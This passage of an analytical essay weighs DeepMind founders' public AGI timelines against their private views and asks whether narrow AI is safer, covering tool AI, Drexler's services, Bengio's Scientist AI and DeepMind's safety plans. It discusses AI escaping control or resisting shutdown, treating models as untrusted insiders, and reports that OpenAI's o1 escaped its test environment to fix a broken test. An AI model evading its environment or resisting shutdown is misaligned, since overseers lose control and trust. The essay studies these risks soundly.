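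An anonymous LessWrong commenter with a technical background in AI did argue that DeepMind's work was too narrow to be an immediate danger. In a November 2014 discussion called *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, the commenter wrote that nothing from DeepMind would escape onto the internet any time soon, because its work was "very much grounded in the 'Narrow AI' technologies like machine learning". Another reader replied that DeepMind's work was already AGI, judging by the range of problems its programs could learn to solve. In that case, the reader argued, their being easy to control suggested that AGI might be easier to control than people had thought, not that it was far away.

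Both readers' descriptions were fair, because the first was describing the trained programs and the second was describing the learning method. The second reader's optimistic inference was weaker, because the method had so far produced only game-playing programs, and there was little in them to control.

### Whether the systems were narrow

The first premise was true in 2015, since each network that DeepMind trained on an Atari game could play only that game.

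The press sometimes overstated what DeepMind's program could do. Mizroch wrongly told his readers that DeepMind had built a machine that could carry knowledge from one game to the next, and said this breakthrough had "rekindled anxiety" about AI. If Suleyman knew that journalists were making this mistake, he could have calmed people by correcting it, and his argument that the program was narrow would have been accurate. Nothing in Mizroch's report suggests that he corrected it. He may not have wanted to tell a business audience that his company's most famous program was less impressive than the press believed.

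In his 2011 answers for LessWrong, Legg was asked what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn to play "a really wide range of games" from what it saw, and "transfer understanding across games". By 2015 DeepMind had roughly the first half of this. A founder who thought this way would have seen the Atari programs as real progress towards AGI, with transfer as an important missing part. The statement that today's systems are narrow was accurate, but it left out that the researchers had a list of what to fix and had already started on it.

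DeepMind's other work also suggested that it wanted more than programs for specific problems. In December 2016, the week of Suleyman's talk, it opened DeepMind Lab to outside researchers. They could use this three-dimensional world, which resembled a video game, to test an agent's memory and its ability to find its way around.

### Whether general AI was decades away

Legg had been publishing a much earlier date. On 31 December 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, as he had for years. Assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war", he gave a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of later dates. The mode, or most likely year, was 2025, and the mean was 2028 because the tail pulls the average later.

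Those two numbers determine the rest of the curve if we assume that it starts in 2011. The mean is then 17 years after the start and the mode 14. In a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the mode equals e^(1.5σ²), where σ measures the spread, so σ is about 0.36. The median is then about 2027, with only about a 2% chance that AGI arrives after 2045, three decades from Hassabis's news conference. In his answers for LessWrong the same year, Legg was less certain. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. By either estimate, he thought "many, many decades" was unlikely.

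| Forecast made | By | Forecast | Roughly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg | Mean 2028, mode 2025 | Late 2020s |
| 2015 | All three founders | "a generation" | 2035 to 2045 |
| Early 2015 | Hassabis | "many, many decades" before anything worrying | 2045 at the earliest |
| December 2016 | Suleyman | 20 years or more | 2036 or later |
| Recent | Legg | Even chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 | 2028, with full AGI in the early 2030s |
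| Recent | Hassabis | Very good chance within five years | Around 2030 |

The dates for "a generation" and "many, many decades" assume that a generation is 20 to 30 years and that "many, many" means at least three decades. The founders could have meant a generation of people more than a length of time. But they added that the wait would disappoint "the most optimistic observers", so they evidently had a long period in mind.

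The Edge essay that Legg signed is hard to reconcile with his own forecast. In 2015, he thought the most likely date was ten years away. It seems doubtful that he has become more cautious since 2011, because his estimate today is almost the same. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he sees a 50 percent chance that by 2028 an agent will be able to do the mental tasks most people typically do, and he expects AGI covering the full range of human thought three to six years after that. More likely, "a generation" was a compromise among three authors, or Legg was willing to let readers assume a later date than his own.

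Hassabis's recent accounts are also hard to reconcile with what he said in 2015. He has described DeepMind as a 20-year project that began in 2010 and is on track, according to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a set of notes on an effective altruism forum. In an interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, transcribed as *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and said his view had not really changed. If he had expected to finish around 2030 all along, then he thought AGI was about fifteen years away when he told journalists at the news conference that there was nothing to worry about for many, many decades.

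Hassabis was already impatient in 2010, before DeepMind had done anything, when he objected to copying the brain cell by cell partly because it would take at least 50 years. This suggests that he didn't invent the schedule in hindsight, although people tend to remember their past forecasts as better than they were, and a founder whose project looks likely to succeed on time has a motive to recall having had a schedule.

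Nobody can yet be certain that the third premise was false, since Hassabis and Legg still think AGI hasn't arrived. If it arrives around 2030, Suleyman's "20 years or so" will have been a few years too long, a reasonable error for such a forecast, and Hassabis's version will have been badly wrong. Legg's smaller predictions were somewhat too early. In 2011 he also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly learned for itself, but no single system had all of these by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a network that could play games, chat and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022.

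Hassabis's claim at the news conference also covered more than AGI, because he was talking about any technology "that we need to worry about". He abandoned that claim within eight years. In January 2023 he told Time that AI was "on the cusp" of being able to make tools that could deeply damage human civilisation, and compared some of his competitors to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". He did not think AGI had arrived by then. The argument that AGI was far off did not account for a dangerous technology arriving before it, as this one had.

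Even if the third premise were true, it wouldn't show that concern in 2015 was premature, because that depends on how long it takes to make AGI safe. If the work needs thirty years and AGI is thirty years away, people should start at once. The founders seem to have agreed, since they wanted the discussion to begin immediately and counted the years before AGI as time for safety research. They objected to panic and to how much attention Hollywood's version of the danger was getting.

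### Musk's deleted comment

Musk made the same distinction between narrow and general AI in November 2014 but came to the opposite conclusion. In a comment that appeared briefly on Edge, under a piece by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he wrote that AI was progressing incredibly fast and added in brackets, "I'm not referring to narrow AI". He wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had "no idea how fast". He expected a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most".

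The comment soon disappeared, and some LessWrong readers suspected a hoax. One of them thought "10 years at most" too overconfident and inarticulate for Musk. But Musk's spokespeople confirmed that the comment was genuine, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. Business Insider described Musk as posting it himself, but Benson explains that he had emailed it to John Brockman, Edge's publisher, and that it went onto the website by accident. Musk therefore probably didn't write it for the public.

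The copies differ slightly. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence" in the first sentence where others have only "artificial intelligence", but the remark in brackets makes the meaning the same. It also includes a sentence missing from some others, in which Musk calls himself "normally super pro technology" and says he had never raised the issue "until recent months". This is consistent with his first known public warning, on CNBC that June, though Hassabis had visited SpaceX about two years earlier.

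Musk's forecast ran out in November 2024, ten years after his email, and no disaster from general AI had happened by then. The incidents that Hassabis called early warning shots came about two years later, and even he said they weren't major. "Something seriously dangerous" is vague enough that someone could find an example to defend the forecast, but not an obvious one. Musk had seen DeepMind from the inside as an investor, yet his forecast was far too early. The forecast its founders made within about two months of his, around the end of 2014, now looks likely to have been too late. They may have been thinking of Musk when they wrote their essay for the same website. They didn't name him, but few people had predicted trouble from AI so soon and so publicly.

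Musk's comment also suggests what AI companies were saying in private. He wrote that the leading ones recognised the danger but believed they could "shape and control the digital superintelligences" and stop bad ones from escaping into the internet. He had just named DeepMind and no other company, so he was probably describing, at least in part, conversations with Hassabis or his colleagues. If so, they had given him the same argument from human control that Suleyman later gave in public, but about superintelligence rather than washing machines.

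### Whether the reassurances fit the 2012 warning

Hassabis could have believed both what he told Musk in 2012 and most of what he told the public in 2015. No account of their conversation has him saying when superintelligent machines might arrive. A person can think that such machines could one day follow people to Mars and also that nobody need fear a program that plays *Breakout*. His public statements fit this reading well, because he nearly always followed the reassurance with a call to start discussing the risks. The open letter on AI research that all three founders signed in January 2015 also fits it.

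A difference between present and future systems explains why Hassabis would be calm about Atari, but not why he would tell journalists that anything worrying was many, many decades away if he was running a 20-year project and Legg, his chief scientific partner, expected AGI in the 2020s. He may have sincerely thought Legg was too optimistic. If not, he chose the most reassuring timeline he could defend.

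There is some evidence that Hassabis spoke differently in private. On 2 January 2016, two months after he warned the British Museum audience against getting "carried away with science-fiction scenarios", he emailed Musk about OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly. He wrote that there were good arguments that this approach was "actually very dangerous" and might "increase the risk to the world". Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) prints the message, which was an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Hassabis included a link to an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex. Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable very quickly. By his summary, if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps somebody unscrupulous with a lot of computers to build the unsafe kind first.

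That is a science-fiction scenario, and Hassabis was treating it as a reason to change what companies did in 2016. But the email is less damaging than it looks, because it gives no date for the danger. Someone who expects a hard takeoff in 2050 could still object to habits of openness that would be hard to break later. Hassabis had also told the museum audience that DeepMind might not always publish its work. And he had a motive for exaggerating the danger to Musk, whose new laboratory was competing for DeepMind's researchers and using openness to attract them.

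The founders' public statements are also evidence against a deliberate policy of telling investors one thing and the public another. Legg's forecasts were publicly available on his blog and on LessWrong, and Hassabis told a lecture hall full of television executives that he was trying to build AGI. But the founders did adjust their emphasis. In 2026, Hassabis more or less admitted doing this in his recent language when he told Axios that he had picked provocative terms to make governments hurry. In 2015, when he seems to have thought the public was too frightened, he would have had a similar reason to pick calming terms. There was also a commercial reason, since Google had just paid several hundred million dollars for DeepMind and wanted to use its technology in ordinary products.

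A simpler explanation for Suleyman's remarks is that he disagreed with Legg. In 2011 Legg had called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Four years later Suleyman told a conference that "our perspective" at DeepMind was that existential risk had become a distraction. He can't have been speaking for Legg, unless Legg had changed his mind completely. Suleyman also thought general AI was too far off to measure, whereas Legg had estimated how far off it was, giving a mean and a mode.

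Suleyman kept his view after he left the company, when he no longer had to protect DeepMind or Google. In September 2023 he called AI's existential threat a "completely bonkers distraction" from "like 101 more practical issues" (Confino, 2023, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*). Around then he also complained that talk of superintelligence had led policymakers to decide the whole subject was not for them. So he objected at least partly to the effect of the talk, and he may have thought the danger less absurd than "bonkers" suggests, since he had pressed harder than the other founders for an ethics board to govern AGI.

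But a disagreement between founders can't explain Hassabis's statements, because he gave both the warning and the most sweeping reassurance. Most likely he meant the warning for the future and the reassurance for the present, and made that future sound further away than he privately hoped it was. The evidence that he exaggerated the distance is an objection he made in 2010, his partner's published forecasts and his own later memories, which are enough to suspect it but not to establish it. His forecasts could also have honestly changed in both directions. Many researchers moved their dates earlier after language models improved, and Hassabis may have done the same and forgotten it.

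## Whether narrow AI is in fact less dangerous

Anyone who finds narrow AI reassuring is assuming, more or less, that narrow systems cannot threaten humanity, although DeepMind's founders are not known to have claimed this. The assumption is largely true if the danger is a machine escaping human control, but much less true if the danger is people using a machine to do harm, because a specialised tool can be very good at something harmful.

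### Why a Go program cannot scheme

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge; goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others; and affordances, the actions open to a system. Lead author Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues think a machine needs all three to escape human control, so taking away any one would remove most of that risk.

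AlphaGo has a goal, since it prefers winning to losing. But to resist being switched off, it would have to do several other things:

1. Represent the fact that it is a program on a computer that people can switch off.
2. Work out that being switched off would stop it from winning.
3. Find something it could do to prevent this.
4. Do it.

AlphaGo can't complete even step 1, because it has no representation of anything outside the board. If it reached step 4, it could only place a stone. For the same reasons, it can't make money, copy itself or deceive its operators.

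A narrow system can become extraordinarily skilled very quickly without learning about anything outside its task. In a 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, Hassabis described watching AlphaZero teach itself chess in a day. It moved at random in the morning, he could still just about compete with it at lunchtime, and by dinner it was better than the world champion. A general system that improved this fast would look a lot like the start of Good's intelligence explosion, but AlphaZero improved only at chess and learned nothing about people.

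Musk's spam filter, which gets rid of spam by getting rid of people, is an example of a general system with a narrow goal, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that narrow AI is less dangerous. The filter would have to know that people send spam and how to kill them, and a system that knew all this would no longer be narrow.

The argument is weaker for narrow systems whose task involves the outside world. Bengio and his colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a narrow agent, and accept that narrowness can't entirely remove the risks of agency. A system that only broke into computers would be more worrying. Though narrow, it would need to know a great deal about networks, and it might be able to copy itself onto other machines. A narrow system's safety depends more on what its tasks are than on how few it has. Chess and Go are unusually reassuring examples because nothing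 in either game refers to the world outside it.

Narrow systems can also do damage by accident, without any hidden aims. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. The software was trading faster than people could work out what was wrong.

### What people can do with a narrow tool

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had used their drug-discovery model to look for poisons. Within six hours, it generated some 40,000 molecules with high predicted toxicity. The researchers ran the test for a conference on the security risks of new technology and did not make any of the molecules.

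Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that the screening software often missed. The team helped the software's makers fix the problem before publishing, and the improved software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. This research, too, took place on computers, without anyone making the proteins.

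The studies show that a system with no goals and no knowledge of the world can help people do serious harm, but neither shows that a narrow system could threaten humanity as a whole. Somebody would have to turn a list of molecules into a weapon, and a poison mostly harms people near where somebody releases it. A disease is more worrying because it can spread, but somebody would still have to make it, and the *Science* paper shows that defenders can improve their checks.

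It is unclear whether narrow tools are better or worse than general ones in this respect. A general model could help an inexperienced person with many different steps, while a specialised tool mostly helps people who already know what they are doing. But developers can train a general model to refuse harmful requests. A protein-design tool can't understand why somebody wants a protein, so only the people who control access to it can refuse a request.

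General systems have a related problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is safer in one way, but also more useful to someone who wants to cause great harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

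Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separate the dangers in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes four kinds of risk, which they say apply to AI in general and not only to AGI. The last column of the table, added here, applies the arguments above.

| Risk | What happens | How much narrowness helps |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to do harm | A little: the tool has fewer harmful uses, but it can't recognise and refuse them |
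| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | A great deal: a narrow system usually lacks the knowledge |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without realising it | Somewhat: it usually controls less, but it may not notice an unusual situation |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | Hardly at all |

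Hassabis's 2012 warning that machines might decide to get rid of people was about misalignment. Building narrow AI is therefore a good answer to that particular warning, as long as the systems stay narrow.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Narrowness makes a system safer by limiting what it knows, which also limits its uses. A more ambitious idea is to build a machine with broad knowledge but no goals. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in May 2012, the year Hassabis talked to Musk.

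In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend giving money to the institute, a non-profit that hoped to make superintelligent machines safe by working out goals that would make them "Friendly". Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for a machine's friendliness, he would still have put the chance of disaster above 90%, because people would be betting everything on a complicated theory without testing it first.

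His alternative was a machine that worked like Google Maps, which compares possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two steps:

1. Both calculate which action would best achieve a given result.
2. The agent carries out the action. The tool explains the action and its likely effects to a person.

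Karnofsky argued that a tool of this kind would have no reason to trick anyone, because it would not be trying to achieve anything. It could still misunderstand a question and give a bad answer. He thought people should expect AGI to take this form because almost all existing software did. He had discussed the idea in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who also backed DeepMind, so at least one person close to the company knew about it early.

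Karnofsky's tool could be at least as general as a human expert, so his argument doesn't support the claim that narrow AI is safe. His argument is closer to Suleyman's public description of AI in 2015 as a tool "that we control", although DeepMind's best-known programs at the time were agents.

The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, admitted that it had not written a clear answer to the point about tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, then wrote *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, in which he renamed the proposed machine a "planning Oracle". If people follow a machine's plan even though it is too complicated for them to check, it matters little that the machine did not carry out the plan itself. A short forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, adds that the machine is one of its owner's most powerful resources, so the best plan it can find may be to let it act.

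### Why tools become agents

The best-known reply came a few years later in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who argued that agents will win out over tools because they are more economically valuable and more intelligent. The economic argument is that people ask for directions because they want to arrive, so they will prefer a self-driving car to a map, other things being equal.

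Competition also pushes firms to remove people from decisions. If a trading decision takes one second for the computer and one for the person who approves it, even an infinitely fast computer would only halve the total time, so the firm can gain much more by removing the person. Gwern thought this made disasters like Knight Capital's unsurprising, since no firm could keep many people in the process and stay profitable.

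The people who remain may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A person who approves a machine's answers all day may also start approving them without much thought.

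Gwern gave more weight to the claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools, and spent most of the essay on it. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next. It can also do whatever a tool does, by taking no action except to answer. So the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when not to act.

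This claim has held up less clearly than the one about economics. Language models gained most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting on the world. But Gwern also noticed that OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents very well. This counts against the idea that a system trained only to predict will stay a tool, because people write a great deal about pursuing goals.

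The economic prediction now looks right. Companies are selling agents, and Hassabis told Abram that people want them because they will be "very useful assistants". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a recent restatement of the case from If Anyone Builds It, adds that developers can't keep a system docile just by wanting to, because training it to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

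When people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, he replied in 2012 that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the institute's theory of friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That is a fair criticism of the institute, but it means that tool AI is safe only if somebody can prevent other people from building agents. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped to lead, he wrote that he had once guessed that experts had strong reasons not to worry about AI, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. After getting to know the field better, he no longer thought so.

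### Many services instead of one machine

Eric Drexler, an American engineer then at Oxford, tried to show that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without building a single general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the observation that AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks. If AI automates more and more of those tasks, people will be able to produce a new specialised system for almost anything they want done. Together, these systems would be as capable as a superintelligence, although each would have a limited job. In a set of slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he said that a comprehensive range of services would provide the generality that the "G" in AGI stands for.

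Drexler's proposal is the most serious attempt to defend something like narrowness at the level of superintelligence. It doesn't require systems to be as ignorant of the world as AlphaGo. A translation service, for example, might need to know a great deal to translate well, but Drexler thinks it could be safe because its only task would still be to translate.

He did not think the services would be harmless. One chapter of his report is called "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and the risks listed in its headings include services helping bad actors or making dangerous agents easier to build. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds the worry that a system made of specialised tools might start to behave like an agent even though none of its parts is one. This is at least possible, since a company can pursue a goal even when each employee does one small job. Judging whether such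 a system was safe would therefore require examining how the parts worked together, as well as how narrow each one was.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different design in 2025, called Scientist AI. It would have broad knowledge and might eventually be more intelligent than people, but it would have no goals, and its only action would be to answer questions with probabilities. One part would propose theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to work out how likely an answer is.

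| Design | Knowledge | Goals | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | One game | Winning | Moves in the game |
| Karnofsky's tool | General | None | Displaying its results |
| Drexler's services | Whatever each task needs | Limited to each task | Limited to each task |
| Scientist AI | General | None | Giving probabilities |

Two features are meant to keep the system from having goals. First, it would treat most human writing as evidence of what somebody claimed. For example, it would learn "this person wrote that the drug works" and separately estimate whether the drug does work. It could therefore study people who lie or seek power without learning to imitate them. Second, its training would never reward an answer for its effects. A system rewarded for a particular election result might skew its forecast to influence voters, but this one would learn only from a fixed set of data.

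*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a mathematical proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the system would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Such patterns should be rare among the predictors that training could produce, and nothing in the training would favour them. The paper specifies what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but does not yet provide a complete method for it.

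The proof also doesn't cover misuse. In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues acknowledged that people could use a Scientist AI to help design weapons or propaganda. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. They propose using a second copy of the system to estimate the harm an answer might do and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. They also want laws and treaties, because they don't think technical measures are enough.

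A forum critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an agent. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, has also given some support to Gwern's argument, because it was founded to build AI without agency but has found reasons to add some. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that agentic extensions of Scientist AI "are precisely the directions of current research". The extensions would keep the agency in separate software that people can inspect, which may be much safer than leaving it hidden in a neural network.

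### Where Google DeepMind now sees the danger

Shah, Legg and their colleagues wrote their April 2025 paper about systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. They found it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030 and saw no fundamental obstacle to AI going beyond human ability. They focused on misuse and misalignment because they thought that ordinary safety engineering would make severe harm from mistakes unlikely and that structural risks needed new norms or institutions.

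To prevent misuse, DeepMind would test whether a model has dangerous abilities, then restrict who can use it and protect it from theft. It would address misalignment by first trying to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals, then treating the model as an "untrusted insider" in case the training has failed. DeepMind is therefore planning for models that might work against it, which it would have had little reason to do for a program that plays Atari games.

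In the paper, Shah and his colleagues describe a more careful version of the argument from narrowness, which they call an "inability" safety case. Developers argue that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause harm. They could easily have made this case for DeepMind's programs in 2015. It is better than calling a system narrow because it depends on tests of specific dangerous abilities. Developers have to repeat those tests as models improve, and an argument that holds for one model may not hold for the next.

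Google DeepMind applies this approach through its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules about which abilities call for extra precautions. In September 2025 the company expanded the framework to cover models that are dangerously good at manipulating people. The expansion also covered models that might interfere when people try to redirect them or shut them down, which AlphaGo could not have attempted.

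Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, presented the April paper as a warning of existential threats and noted that some experts disagreed. The paper was DeepMind's main plan for safe AGI, published thirteen years after Hassabis warned Musk about superintelligent machines. But in it, Shah and his colleagues left "novel risks from superintelligence", perhaps the most relevant subject here, for future work because they thought it more practical to prepare for the next few steps in capability.

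The company also wants to combine generality with agency. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the paper for the public, lists among the benefits of AGI that, with agentic abilities, it could plan and "execute actions autonomously". Such a system would have all three properties that Bengio and his colleagues consider dangerous in combination.

### Hassabis's preference for tools like AlphaFold

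In 2025 Hassabis told the *Guardian* that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". When Abram asked him about the remark the following year, Hassabis described much the same slower path to AGI as he had at Stanford, but with a delay of up to two decades. In the meantime, he said, DeepMind could have built many "narrow AIs, like AlphaFold", giving people new medicines, materials and sources of energy without waiting for AGI.

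Hassabis accepts that narrow systems could provide some of the most important benefits he has promised from AGI, so he has less reason to hurry to build it. He also accepts that companies are now developing AI less carefully than they should for such an important technology. But he sees advantages in their approach, including that the public can get used to AI gradually and that millions of users find faults a laboratory would miss.

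Hassabis did not say that narrow AI is safe, or that it should replace AGI. The narrow tools he had in mind would have used the general algorithms DeepMind was developing for AGI, and work on AGI would have continued alongside them. When Abram asked about the dangers, he named bad actors who turn AI to harmful ends and AI that goes "rogue" as it becomes more capable. More systems like AlphaFold would have done little about bad actors. They would have delayed the danger of rogue AI only if other companies had also been willing to wait.

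AlphaFold's later history suggests how hard it would have been for a company to make narrow scientific tools its main business. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the team, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Outside scientists mostly thought the breakup was reasonable, since AlphaFold had largely done what DeepMind built it to do and other groups were extending the work. The breakup is therefore only weak evidence that Google has lost interest in narrow scientific tools.
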